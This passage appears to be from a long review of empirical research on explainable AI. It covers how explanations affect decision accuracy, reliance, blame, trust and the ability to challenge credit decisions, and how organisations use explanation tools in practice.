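Trials of real decisions are expensive, so researchers often use a proxy task instead, asking people to predict the AI's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim include versions of this task among their tests, as do Hoffman and colleagues. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it leads to the same conclusions as a real decision.

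Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. As an explanation, participants saw either four other plates that the AI had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Either explanation could expose a mistake. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four similar plates revealed the error.

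In the proxy experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar plates, and 62 per cent said they preferred that version. A developer with only these results would choose to show similar plates, mainly because people liked them.

In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves:

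| Condition | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | 46% |
| AI's recommendation | 19 | 68% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 65 | 74% |

In the comparison that isolates their effect, the explanations raised accuracy by 6 points (p = 0.02). This result is less secure than the p-value suggests, because the reported test seems to treat about 2,000 answers as independent, though they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom saw no explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results. There was no complementary performance, because participants using the AI did not beat the 75 per cent it would have scored alone. Without help, participants did slightly worse than a coin toss, so they had plenty of room to improve.

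This time people preferred the list of ingredients, by 63 per cent to 37, and trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, people with the list gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for people who saw similar plates. When the AI was right, the figures were 81 and 78 per cent, too close to distinguish. So the proxy task had not shown an important difference in performance, and participants in the real task put more trust in the explanation that left them more exposed to errors.

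Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the two tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its output, but they can judge a plate of food without reading the explanation. A smaller study, in which 11 people talked through their decisions aloud, fits this idea. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, even though they were doing the real task. Talking aloud may have made them think harder.

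The similar plates were also easy to check, because anyone can see that churros aren't chips. Buijsman reads the literature as showing that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to verify, which would predict this result. A list of ingredients takes more work to check, since the reader has to find each one on the plate and know how much fat it contains.

### People who barely read the explanation

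In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study trust but ended up focusing on attention. Their 283 online participants each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra support. For each student, participants made a first choice from a table of grades, family background and debts, then saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each input as colours in the table, a bar chart or text.

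In the second of two rounds, Spillner and colleagues checked whether people read the explanations by hiding in one of them an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion.

Participants' first choices were right 65.5 per cent of the time and their final choices 72.3 per cent, close to the AI's 73 per cent, so they weren't clicking at random. In the hidden test, the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, which gave them little reason to keep reading. Across the study, people took about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means explanations do little to correct errors that the person and the AI share. If a loan officer and a model both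 misjudge an applicant, perhaps because of the same bias, the officer will glance at the explanation and move on.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, the figures were 76.7 and 73.3 per cent. The text made these people much more willing to change their minds, and they were almost as willing when their first choice had been right. People with experience of AI were more discriminating, and switched 51.1 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 per cent when it was wrong.

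These comparisons are exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues describe the subgroup figures without testing them, and the groups with text and with no explanation came from different rounds. The AI also differed between rounds. In the earlier one, the researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and then constructed explanations to fit them, while the later one used a real model with SHAP scores. The differences may therefore be due to the AI as well as the format. The neglect of the explanations is harder to attribute to the study design, although paid online workers may read less carefully than a student adviser would.

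Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. But in Spillner and colleagues' data, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to abandon it, which could make them ignore good advice. Spillner and colleagues also cite later work by Buçinca and others, who found that designs that force people to think reduced overreliance more than plain explanations did, but that people liked them less. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to pick one that reduces overreliance less.

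### Explanations written by a language model

A large language model can write a fluent explanation for any prediction and make it as persuasive as the developer likes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect people's decisions. The 320 participants judged cases drawn from real records. Half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student passed a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the data and the instructions.

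Every participant saw the person's details and the AI's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word, partly to encourage people to read it. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The trial had no group working without the AI, but it doesn't need one to isolate the effect of the explanation.

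Marusich and colleagues preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the AI's prediction alone, and the increase was nearly significant for persuasive explanations. The increase was smaller for extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

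In a further, exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not rise too. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when it was wrong, but those who also read a paragraph in its favour were worse at this. This may be because the model was instructed to give its answer and then explain it, so every paragraph supported the answer, right or wrong. By contrast, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment could see from the similar plates that the AI had made a mistake.

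The trial could have missed a small benefit. Suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and explanations make people follow it 5 points more often, whether it is right or wrong. People would then gain 3.5 correct decisions per hundred and lose 1.5, for a net gain of 2. With 80 people per condition making 20 decisions each, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so a true gain of 2 points would often go undetected. A gain the size of the one in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment would probably have been detected.

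Marusich and colleagues also found that 30 per cent of participants beat the AI with the prediction alone, 31 per cent with neutral explanations and 23 or 24 per cent with the persuasive kinds. These differences were not significant either. The results also do not amount to complementary performance, because some people will beat the AI by luck over only 20 decisions.

GPT-4o was already an old model by the time they finished collecting data. They generated explanations with newer models, compared the texts and concluded that a new experiment would probably give similar results. That is a guess about people based on the properties of texts, and they say it should be tested. The result may also depend on the task. They mention a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, in which Leichtmann and others found that explanations improved decisions.

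### Pooling the experiments

With results this mixed, a single experiment is weak evidence about explanations in general. A meta-analysis combines many experiments by putting their results on a common scale. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported in 74 papers selected from 5,126. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or outcomes, so they yielded 370 effect sizes, a figure sometimes mistaken for the number of studies.

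The scale is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants. If the standard deviation of officers' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points in average accuracy.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). With the officers' spread of 10 points, officers with AI would score 6.4 points higher than officers alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of officer and AI. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers more readily publish experiments in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the shortfall.

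Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing people how confident the AI was made a significant difference to either result. The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need explanations to help them judge the AI's advice are the least able to use them.

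They then propose that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. The evidence on explanations doesn't quite support this. A non-significant difference is compatible with a modest benefit, and the average combines very different kinds of explanation, from highlighted words to similar cases, used by doctors, students and online workers. Results varied greatly between experiments. If some explanations help people and others mislead them, the average could be close to zero even though the choice of explanation matters a lot.

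### Whether people could learn when to trust the AI

The average may be poor partly because most experiments give people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 studies gave participants in any condition the correct answers afterwards.

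They then compared how far people with AI exceeded or fell short of the better of the two alone:

| Effect sizes with explanations | Number | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. This is plausible, because an officer who sees that the model is usually wrong when it gives great weight to a short time in a job can start to overrule it in those cases. Without feedback, she could not discover the pattern.

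But the figures only weakly support a claim about explanations. The interval for the studies with feedback includes zero and is based on 24 effect sizes. No study had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The table also compares feedback with no feedback among people who all saw explanations. Measuring what the explanation adds would require comparing people who had feedback and an explanation with people who had only feedback. A trial with all four combinations could measure the effects of both feedback and explanations.

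In Marusich and colleagues' trial, all participants got feedback after every decision, but explanations still did not improve their accuracy. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, or the one-sided explanations may have given people nothing to learn.

Feedback is unreliable in lending because a borrower may take years to default and refused applicants leave no repayment record. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. Loan officers' situation is therefore closer to the experiments without feedback, where the combination of explanations and AI did worst.

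### Generative AI and a positive association

More recent evidence is, on the surface, more favorable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a meta-analysis that AI agents update with little human work by searching for papers, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images.

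| | Published in 2024 | October 2026 run |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI against people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
| Role of explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

The main pattern is the same in both, although the two sets of papers hardly overlap. The −0.35 is based on far fewer effect sizes than the 0.53, because only 171 of the 1,955 had a measurement of the AI alone. The −0.35 shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments.

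The new result for explanations concerns the gain over people working alone, so it compares experiments in which the AI gave explanations with experiments in which it didn't. This comparison doesn't necessarily show a reversal, because the researchers did not require experiments to test the same system with and without explanations, and very few may have done so.

Comparing gains across experiments can mislead, as a hypothetical pair shows. In one experiment, a strong AI that gives explanations raises people's scores from 60 to 80. In the other, a weak AI that gives none raises them from 60 to 66. Explanations appear to add 14 points, but people might still have scored 80 with the strong AI if it had given no explanations. *AutoAnalysis* also links larger gains to AI that outperforms people, so this is a real risk. If the systems that explain their answers also tend to be more capable, gains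 from capability will be attributed to explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences could be due to chance. A p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a strict correction for about two dozen tests. The larger problem is probably that explanations tend to come with other features, and no correction for the number of tests can separate their effects.

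It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond generative AI. The rules for *AutoAnalysis* exclude simple predictive models, which include most of what a bank would use to score loans. An explanation from a language model also differs from a SHAP score. When someone asks a chatbot how to fix a program, the reasons it gives may contain information she needs to fix it. The explanation would then help her by teaching her about programming, as a textbook could, even if she understood nothing about the model.

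The automation also introduces errors. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about full papers. They attributed most of the disagreements about full papers to files that the second system could not open. They also found that smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone, which is often a sign that small experiments with disappointing results have gone unpublished.

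### What a null result can mean

Explanations may make no difference in a trial for several reasons, and these reasons have different implications for whether to use explanations.

If people had room to improve, read the explanation and still did no better, the explanation itself may be poor. Marusich and colleagues' explanatory paragraphs are a plausible example, because text that supports every prediction does little to help readers find the wrong ones. The remedy is a different explanation, such as one that also gives the evidence against the prediction.

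The task may instead be the reason a trial finds no benefit. Guo and colleagues' benchmarks can show before a trial starts whether the available information leaves room for better decisions. Berger and colleagues cite a related argument by Hullman and others that in some experiments even an ideal decision maker could not have identified the correct answer. It would then be unfair to blame the participants or the explanation. A task can also be so easy that nobody needs the explanation, as Spillner and colleagues found when the AI agreed with people's first choice. Or the trial may be too small to show whether the explanation helps. A bank can reasonably conclude that an explanation isn't worth paying for if the plausible range for its effect is −1 to +1 points, but it learns little from a range of −8 to +10.

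Accuracy at the moment of decision may also be the wrong criterion. In the example of a thousand loans, explanations helped only on appeal. The trials described above gave explanations only to the person making the judgement, and nobody could appeal, so their null results are evidence neither for nor against such a benefit. Defending explanations as a means of accountability requires positive evidence that people use them to question decisions.

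Increased reliance on wrong advice is harder to excuse by judging explanations on accountability instead of task performance. An officer who follows a bad recommendation because its explanation is persuasive has made a worse decision, and if she repeats that explanation to an appeals panel, she also justifies the decision poorly. An explanation that makes her more confident but no better at telling good advice from bad therefore fails on both criteria.

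The experiment with planted errors could distinguish a bad explanation from a bad criterion if it included loan officers as well as applicants. For each file, the researcher would randomly decide whether the officer gets the explanation and whether the applicant does. If the explanation doesn't improve officers' decisions but helps applicants get more errors corrected, accuracy at the first decision was the wrong measure. If it helps neither group, even though both had errors to find and enough time to look, the problem is more likely to be the explanation than the criterion.

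## Experiments on blame, trust and fairness

When an AI system harms somebody, an explanation might change whom people blame. Many advocates of XAI expect it to help people trace a decision back to the humans responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations may make this harder.

### How an explanation might hide the people responsible

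Lima and colleagues start from the responsibility gap, which they trace to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. A machine that keeps learning makes both conditions harder to meet, since neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict what it will do. Lima and colleagues also cite Johnson, who argues that the technology itself does not create the gap, which can arise only if people choose to build and use systems they cannot control or understand.

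Lima and colleagues want developers to take responsibility because developers profit from the systems, usually have the money to compensate victims, and may go on building unsafe systems if nobody holds them responsible. They worry that explanations could help developers avoid responsibility in three steps.

The first step in Lima and colleagues' argument is that a system that gives reasons looks blameworthy. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which blaming someone means responding to the reasons that person acted on. A system that displays "refused because of two late payments" seems to have acted on a reason. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and others in which bad reasons increased the blame that people received. They also point out that people rely too much on systems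 that explain themselves. This suggests that people think such systems are capable, and people tend to blame those who seem capable of preventing harm. All of this evidence is indirect because none of it compares blame for a system that explains itself with blame for one that doesn't.

On one influential view, people keep meaningful control over a system only if somebody understands its capabilities and effects. A counterfactual explanation seems to give a decision subject, such as a loan applicant, that understanding, so others may conclude that she had some control over the result. Lima and colleagues think this control is mostly an illusion. Telling an applicant that she lacks collateral, for example, doesn't help her get any. They also cite research in which people misused explanations even when they had a background in AI. That research shows that recipients may understand less than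 they appear to, but it doesn't show that anybody blames them for the outcome.

Finally, developers could exploit both impressions, because they decide what an explanation contains and can draw attention to the system's role or to the applicant's. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect action. Their example is US labour law, under which the victim of discrimination has to prove it. A developer who supplies explanations appears to have given the victim the means to do so, even if she can't understand or control the system.

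A court could hold developers liable whatever the public thinks, but Lima and colleagues argue that public opinion influences regulation and that people may resist laws that differ greatly from their own judgements.

### What happened when researchers varied the explanation

Three of the same researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, then tested whether explanations change blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. Participants read a short story in which an AI system made a decision about someone called Taylor, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

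In one story, a technology firm's system rejected Taylor's job application. Some participants were given no reason, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. The other two studies were set in a hospital, where the system classed Taylor as a non-critical patient. After a long wait, Taylor either received medication or died. The last study also included explanations based on race, which doctors may lawfully consider in some decisions about kidney disease.

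The table shows how much of the variation in blame each factor accounted for, after setting aside the other factors in the study (a measure called partial eta squared):

| Factor | AI system | Developer | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given, hiring study | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Reason given, first hospital study | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Reason given, second hospital study | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Severity of harm, first hospital study | 2% | 2% | 7% |
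| Severity of harm, second hospital study | 4% | 3% | 8% |

The discriminatory reasons produced the effects on developers and organisations. When Lima and colleagues pooled the studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much anyone was blamed. Pooling helped because the hiring study on its own had too few participants to detect small effects.

These results are strong evidence against the first step of the 2022 argument. That paper claimed that people may blame a system whose reasons violate their expectations, not that explainability alone makes a system blameworthy. Rejecting a woman because she is a woman is about as clear a violation as a study could test, yet this reason mainly increased blame for the developer, which is what an advocate of accountability would want.

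Participants who blamed the AI system also blamed its developer. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 participants by how their comments justified their ratings. The 417 who pointed to the machine's part in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, and they blamed the developer about 0.3 points more than other participants did. Another 174 rejected the idea of blaming software and gave it almost no blame. These are correlations, but they don't suggest that people blame the machine instead of its makers.

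The last step of the argument, that developers could exploit explanations, is somewhat better supported. Suppose the hiring system rejected Taylor because she was a woman, but the developer displayed the excuse about her experience. Participants who saw that excuse blamed the developer less than those who saw the discriminatory reason, so a developer could benefit from hiding the real reason. Lima and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that developers would have to create such explanations deliberately, since merely showing an explanation didn't shift blame.

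The studies didn't test the claim about decision subjects, because participants never rated how much blame Taylor deserved. That question would be easy to add. A researcher could tell some participants that Taylor would have got the job with two more years of experience, and see whether they blamed her more for the rejection than participants who saw no explanation.

The participants were also bystanders judging a system that decided by itself, and someone who uses AI advice may react differently. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with help from a fallible AI, and gave some of them feature attributions. The explanations had opposing effects. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and attributed more responsibility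 to it, and people who did so were more likely to give up correct answers.

So explanations may lead users to hold an AI system more responsible, even if they don't have that effect on the public. The evidence that this leads users to accept the AI's mistakes is weaker, because the researchers controlled who saw an explanation but not how responsible people thought the AI was. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might both hold the AI responsible and accept its mistakes, without one causing the other.

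How an officer thinks about her role matters for accountability, even when the AI is right. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that uncritical deference interferes with an operator's duty to exercise human judgement. They discuss tools that add some friction to encourage what they call critical trust, such as "reflection machines" and defeaters (pieces of evidence against a conclusion).

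### When people expect to justify a decision

Telling an officer that she will have to justify a decision is a simpler way to stop her treating it as the machine's. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried something similar in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or their performance were significantly less likely to follow an automated aid uncritically, a tendency known as automation bias.

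Accountability doesn't always improve thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of experiments to find out when it reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. They concluded that it helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they must answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decisions.

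People who know what their audience wants to hear may provide it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff are likely to favour quantitative analysis because their supervisors do, and creative staff are likely to favour empathy and personal judgement for the same reason. Making either group justify itself may push it further towards the style its department prefers.

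It also matters whether people answer for the process or for the result, a distinction drawn in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). Even when every loan an officer approves is a sound risk, some borrowers will default. An officer who answers for results has to defend those loans, and may become too cautious. If she answers for her process instead, she can show that she weighed the evidence properly, but she may learn to produce tidy files rather than good decisions.

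An explanation from an AI system could make that danger worse. If the panel only checks that every file contains a reason, the officer can paste in the attribution. Expecting to justify her decision would then encourage her to follow the model, because the attribution already gives her a justification. If the panel asks why she found the attribution convincing and what would have changed her mind, she has to think about it. McLaughlin and Spiess model a penalty for overruling an algorithm, and that penalty would push her towards the advice in either case.

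These possibilities call for a trial that varies explanations and accountability together. Some officers would answer to nobody, some to a panel that checks whether they gave a reason, and some to a panel that questions their reasoning. Half of each group would see explanations. If explanations improved decisions only in front of the questioning panel, a bank that bought the software without setting up the panel would waste its money. The National Academies, writing about intelligence analysts, similarly call accountability "no panacea" and want controlled field trials of any proposed reform.

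### Giving reasons can raise trust

Studies of the public often measure trust. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two kinds of transparency in public decisions: accessibility, meaning that the algorithm is open to inspection, and explainability, meaning that people receive reasons they can understand. One scenario involved a visa denial, where officials have little discretion, and the other involved suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

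In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, explainability affected trust more than accessibility did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision maker, but the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explainability again increased trust, but accessibility mattered too, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists the result for the original paper as mixed. The effect of explanations on trust therefore looks fairly dependable, but its size seems to depend on the setting.

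The content of an explanation may not matter much for trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) used two representative surveys to test a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. The first, with 717 people, compared explanations of the procedure, of the rationale and of both. Each increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting a desired result. The researchers conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, "regardless of the nature of this explanation".

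This is good news for a public body that wants cooperation, but a problem for anyone who uses trust to judge explanations. If people trust a system more because somebody made the effort to explain it, an organisation could gain the same trust with an explanation that contains almost no information.

Better understanding doesn't necessarily bring more trust either. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2024), which covers 1,921 people in 20 countries, reports that people who understood statistics better trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. This makes sense if knowledgeable people see what can go wrong. But an education programme that produced this pattern would look like a failure to a researcher who hoped for more trust in high-stakes systems.

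The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of AI in welfare decisions in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly and left benefit recipients' basic opposition unchanged. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when they were paid to judge it accurately. A survey of the general public could therefore misrepresent how much the people affected by these decisions trust AI.

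A right of appeal strengthens accountability far more than a polite explanation, because it gives the decision subject a forum. Yet the explanations in the Dutch surveys raised trust, while the right of appeal barely did. The studies involved different systems and people, so their effects aren't directly comparable. Still, a government that chose between the two by measuring trust might well choose the explanation.

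Citizens seem to care who demands an account of an AI decision. In the vignette experiment reported in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied who gave the account and who demanded it. Participants saw humans as more legitimate than AI systems in demanding it.

Perceived fairness sometimes depends more on what an explanation says. In the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, participants who read that the system had rejected Taylor because of her sex rated the decision much less fair than those who saw the ordinary reason or none. The reason given accounted for a third of the variation in fairness ratings. Their reaction was warranted, but almost no company would publish such an explanation. With realistic explanations, people have to notice the unfairness themselves.

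### People who feel confident and miss the error

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a credit decision should be challenged. The trial, by staff at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and two outside academics, asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as five different credit applicants. Participants saw each applicant's true details, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

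Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were mistaken refusals:

- The algorithm used a false record of a debt collection account.
- It refused an applicant because of debt collection alone, ignoring his income of £180,000 and his low use of credit.
- It ignored relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, and compared the applicant with past applicants. A second showed only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. A third combined both approaches but covered only the features used, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

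| | List of data | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Spotted the false record | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted the ignored information | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

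People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident and were more likely to say they had enough information, but they were worse at judging its decisions. If people had only been asked whether they had enough information, the decision rule would have ranked first, although it led to the worst judgements.

The list of data was best at exposing bad logic, and feature information was best at exposing false records, although the difference for false records was small. This is the reverse of what one might expect. Belton and colleagues suggest that a description of the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed it, instead of asking whether the logic makes sense. More information also gives people more to search through. The list also showed data that the algorithm had ignored, which made it easy to notice, for example, an income of £280,000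 beside the average for past applicants.

About 94 per cent of participants correctly accepted the justified refusal, whichever explanation they saw. Greater suspicion alone therefore doesn't explain the list's better results, because people who challenged refusals indiscriminately would have done worse on that case.

The trial has limits as a test of real disputes. The researchers counted a refusal as mistaken if it differed from their prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment, and a lender might reasonably disagree about the last two cases. Every group also received an explanation, so the trial can't show that any of the explanations is better than none. But it does show that people's confidence in their ability to challenge a decision can rise while that ability falls.

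### Testing whether trust is warranted

Trust is useful evidence about an explanation only if it falls when the system or the explanation is bad. A researcher can test this by varying both. In one possible design, volunteers play loan applicants, and all of them receive a refusal, so that differences in trust can't come from liking the result. Half face a sound model. The others face a model that penalises their postcode. Each volunteer then receives one of four responses:

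- no explanation;
- an empty explanation, such as "we based this decision on an assessment of your application";
- an accurate explanation of what drove the refusal;
- a plausible explanation about debts and income, whatever actually drove it.

Suppose the volunteers trust the models as follows. The numbers are invented:

| | Trust the sound model | Trust the flawed model | Average | *d′* | *c* |
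|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | −0.39 |
| Accurate | 75% | 35% | 55% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| Plausible | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | −0.67 |

Only the accurate explanation helps people tell the models apart. A researcher who looked at average trust alone would instead choose the plausible explanation, and would rank even the empty one above the accurate one.

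The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share who trust the sound model and *F* the share who trust the flawed one, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\quad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means a general readiness to trust. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the theory to compare two ways of presenting AI support to 290 people. In one, the AI recommended an answer, and in the other, it helped people examine hypotheses. The analysis revealed differences in how people reached decisions that their performance alone would have hidden.

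The test must also give volunteers a fair chance to detect a bad explanation. An applicant who reads that her debts caused the refusal can't tell from the text whether this is true. With what-if access to the model, she can remove the debts and see whether the estimate changes. If volunteers get this access to the flawed model, their trust in the plausible explanation should fall. If it stays at 75 per cent, either they aren't using the access or they don't understand the results.

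Sample size matters because the researcher is comparing one difference with another. With 200 volunteers in each cell, the comparison between two explanations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The trial would reliably detect a gap of 20 points, such as trust falling by 40 points with one explanation and by 20 with another, but it would often miss a gap of 10. The researcher should also record what volunteers do, such as whether they give up part of their payment to appeal, since people may say they distrust a decision and still accept it.

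Another variation would test whether the trust ratings reflect accountability. Half the volunteers could submit an appeal form to a panel with the power to reverse the refusal, and the other half could fill in an identical form that nobody reads. If both groups reported the same trust after receiving their answers, the ratings would not show whether a bank is accountable for its decisions.

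## How organisations use explanations in practice

Outside experiments, in a bank or a hospital for example, managers decide who sees an explanation, and they seldom choose the person the decision is about. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations to find out who gets explanations and what for. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The others, from companies, universities and non-profits, mostly discussed tools their organisations already used.

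### Who sees the explanations

Engineers were the most common users of explanations. They wanted to know whether a model had learned something wrong, usually before it went live. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators in one each, so none was mainly for the people the decisions were about.

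One organisation explained credit models for banks. Before a launch, the banks' risk analysts checked feature attributions to see whether the model relied on the factors a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the attributions to tell an applicant, for instance, that her age accounted for 55 per cent of a decision. The organisation did not yet show the explanations to applicants directly, but hoped to do so later.

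An insurer tried to explain its prices by showing drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When the insurer let the calculation finish, it kept identifying a few very unusual drivers who affected everybody's price, so the results did not explain an ordinary customer's own premium.

Organisations also worried that explanations would reveal private data or expose accidental patterns in the model. An engineer can use an explanation that exposes such a pattern to repair the model. A company has an obvious motive to withhold the same explanation from a customer, although it may be the one she most needs to appeal.

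In all eight uses, the organisations judged explanations by calculation, such as checking whether the scores added up to the model's output. None of the listed criteria measured whether people made better decisions or corrected wrong ones, which are the two standards that researchers argue about.

Most of the organisations that used the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average organisation. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), based on a workshop with the same non-profit, similarly reports that explanations were not reaching users and regulators. Both works predate the spread of large language models, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to explaining decisions than of how many organisations do so now.

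### What institutions ask for before adopting a system

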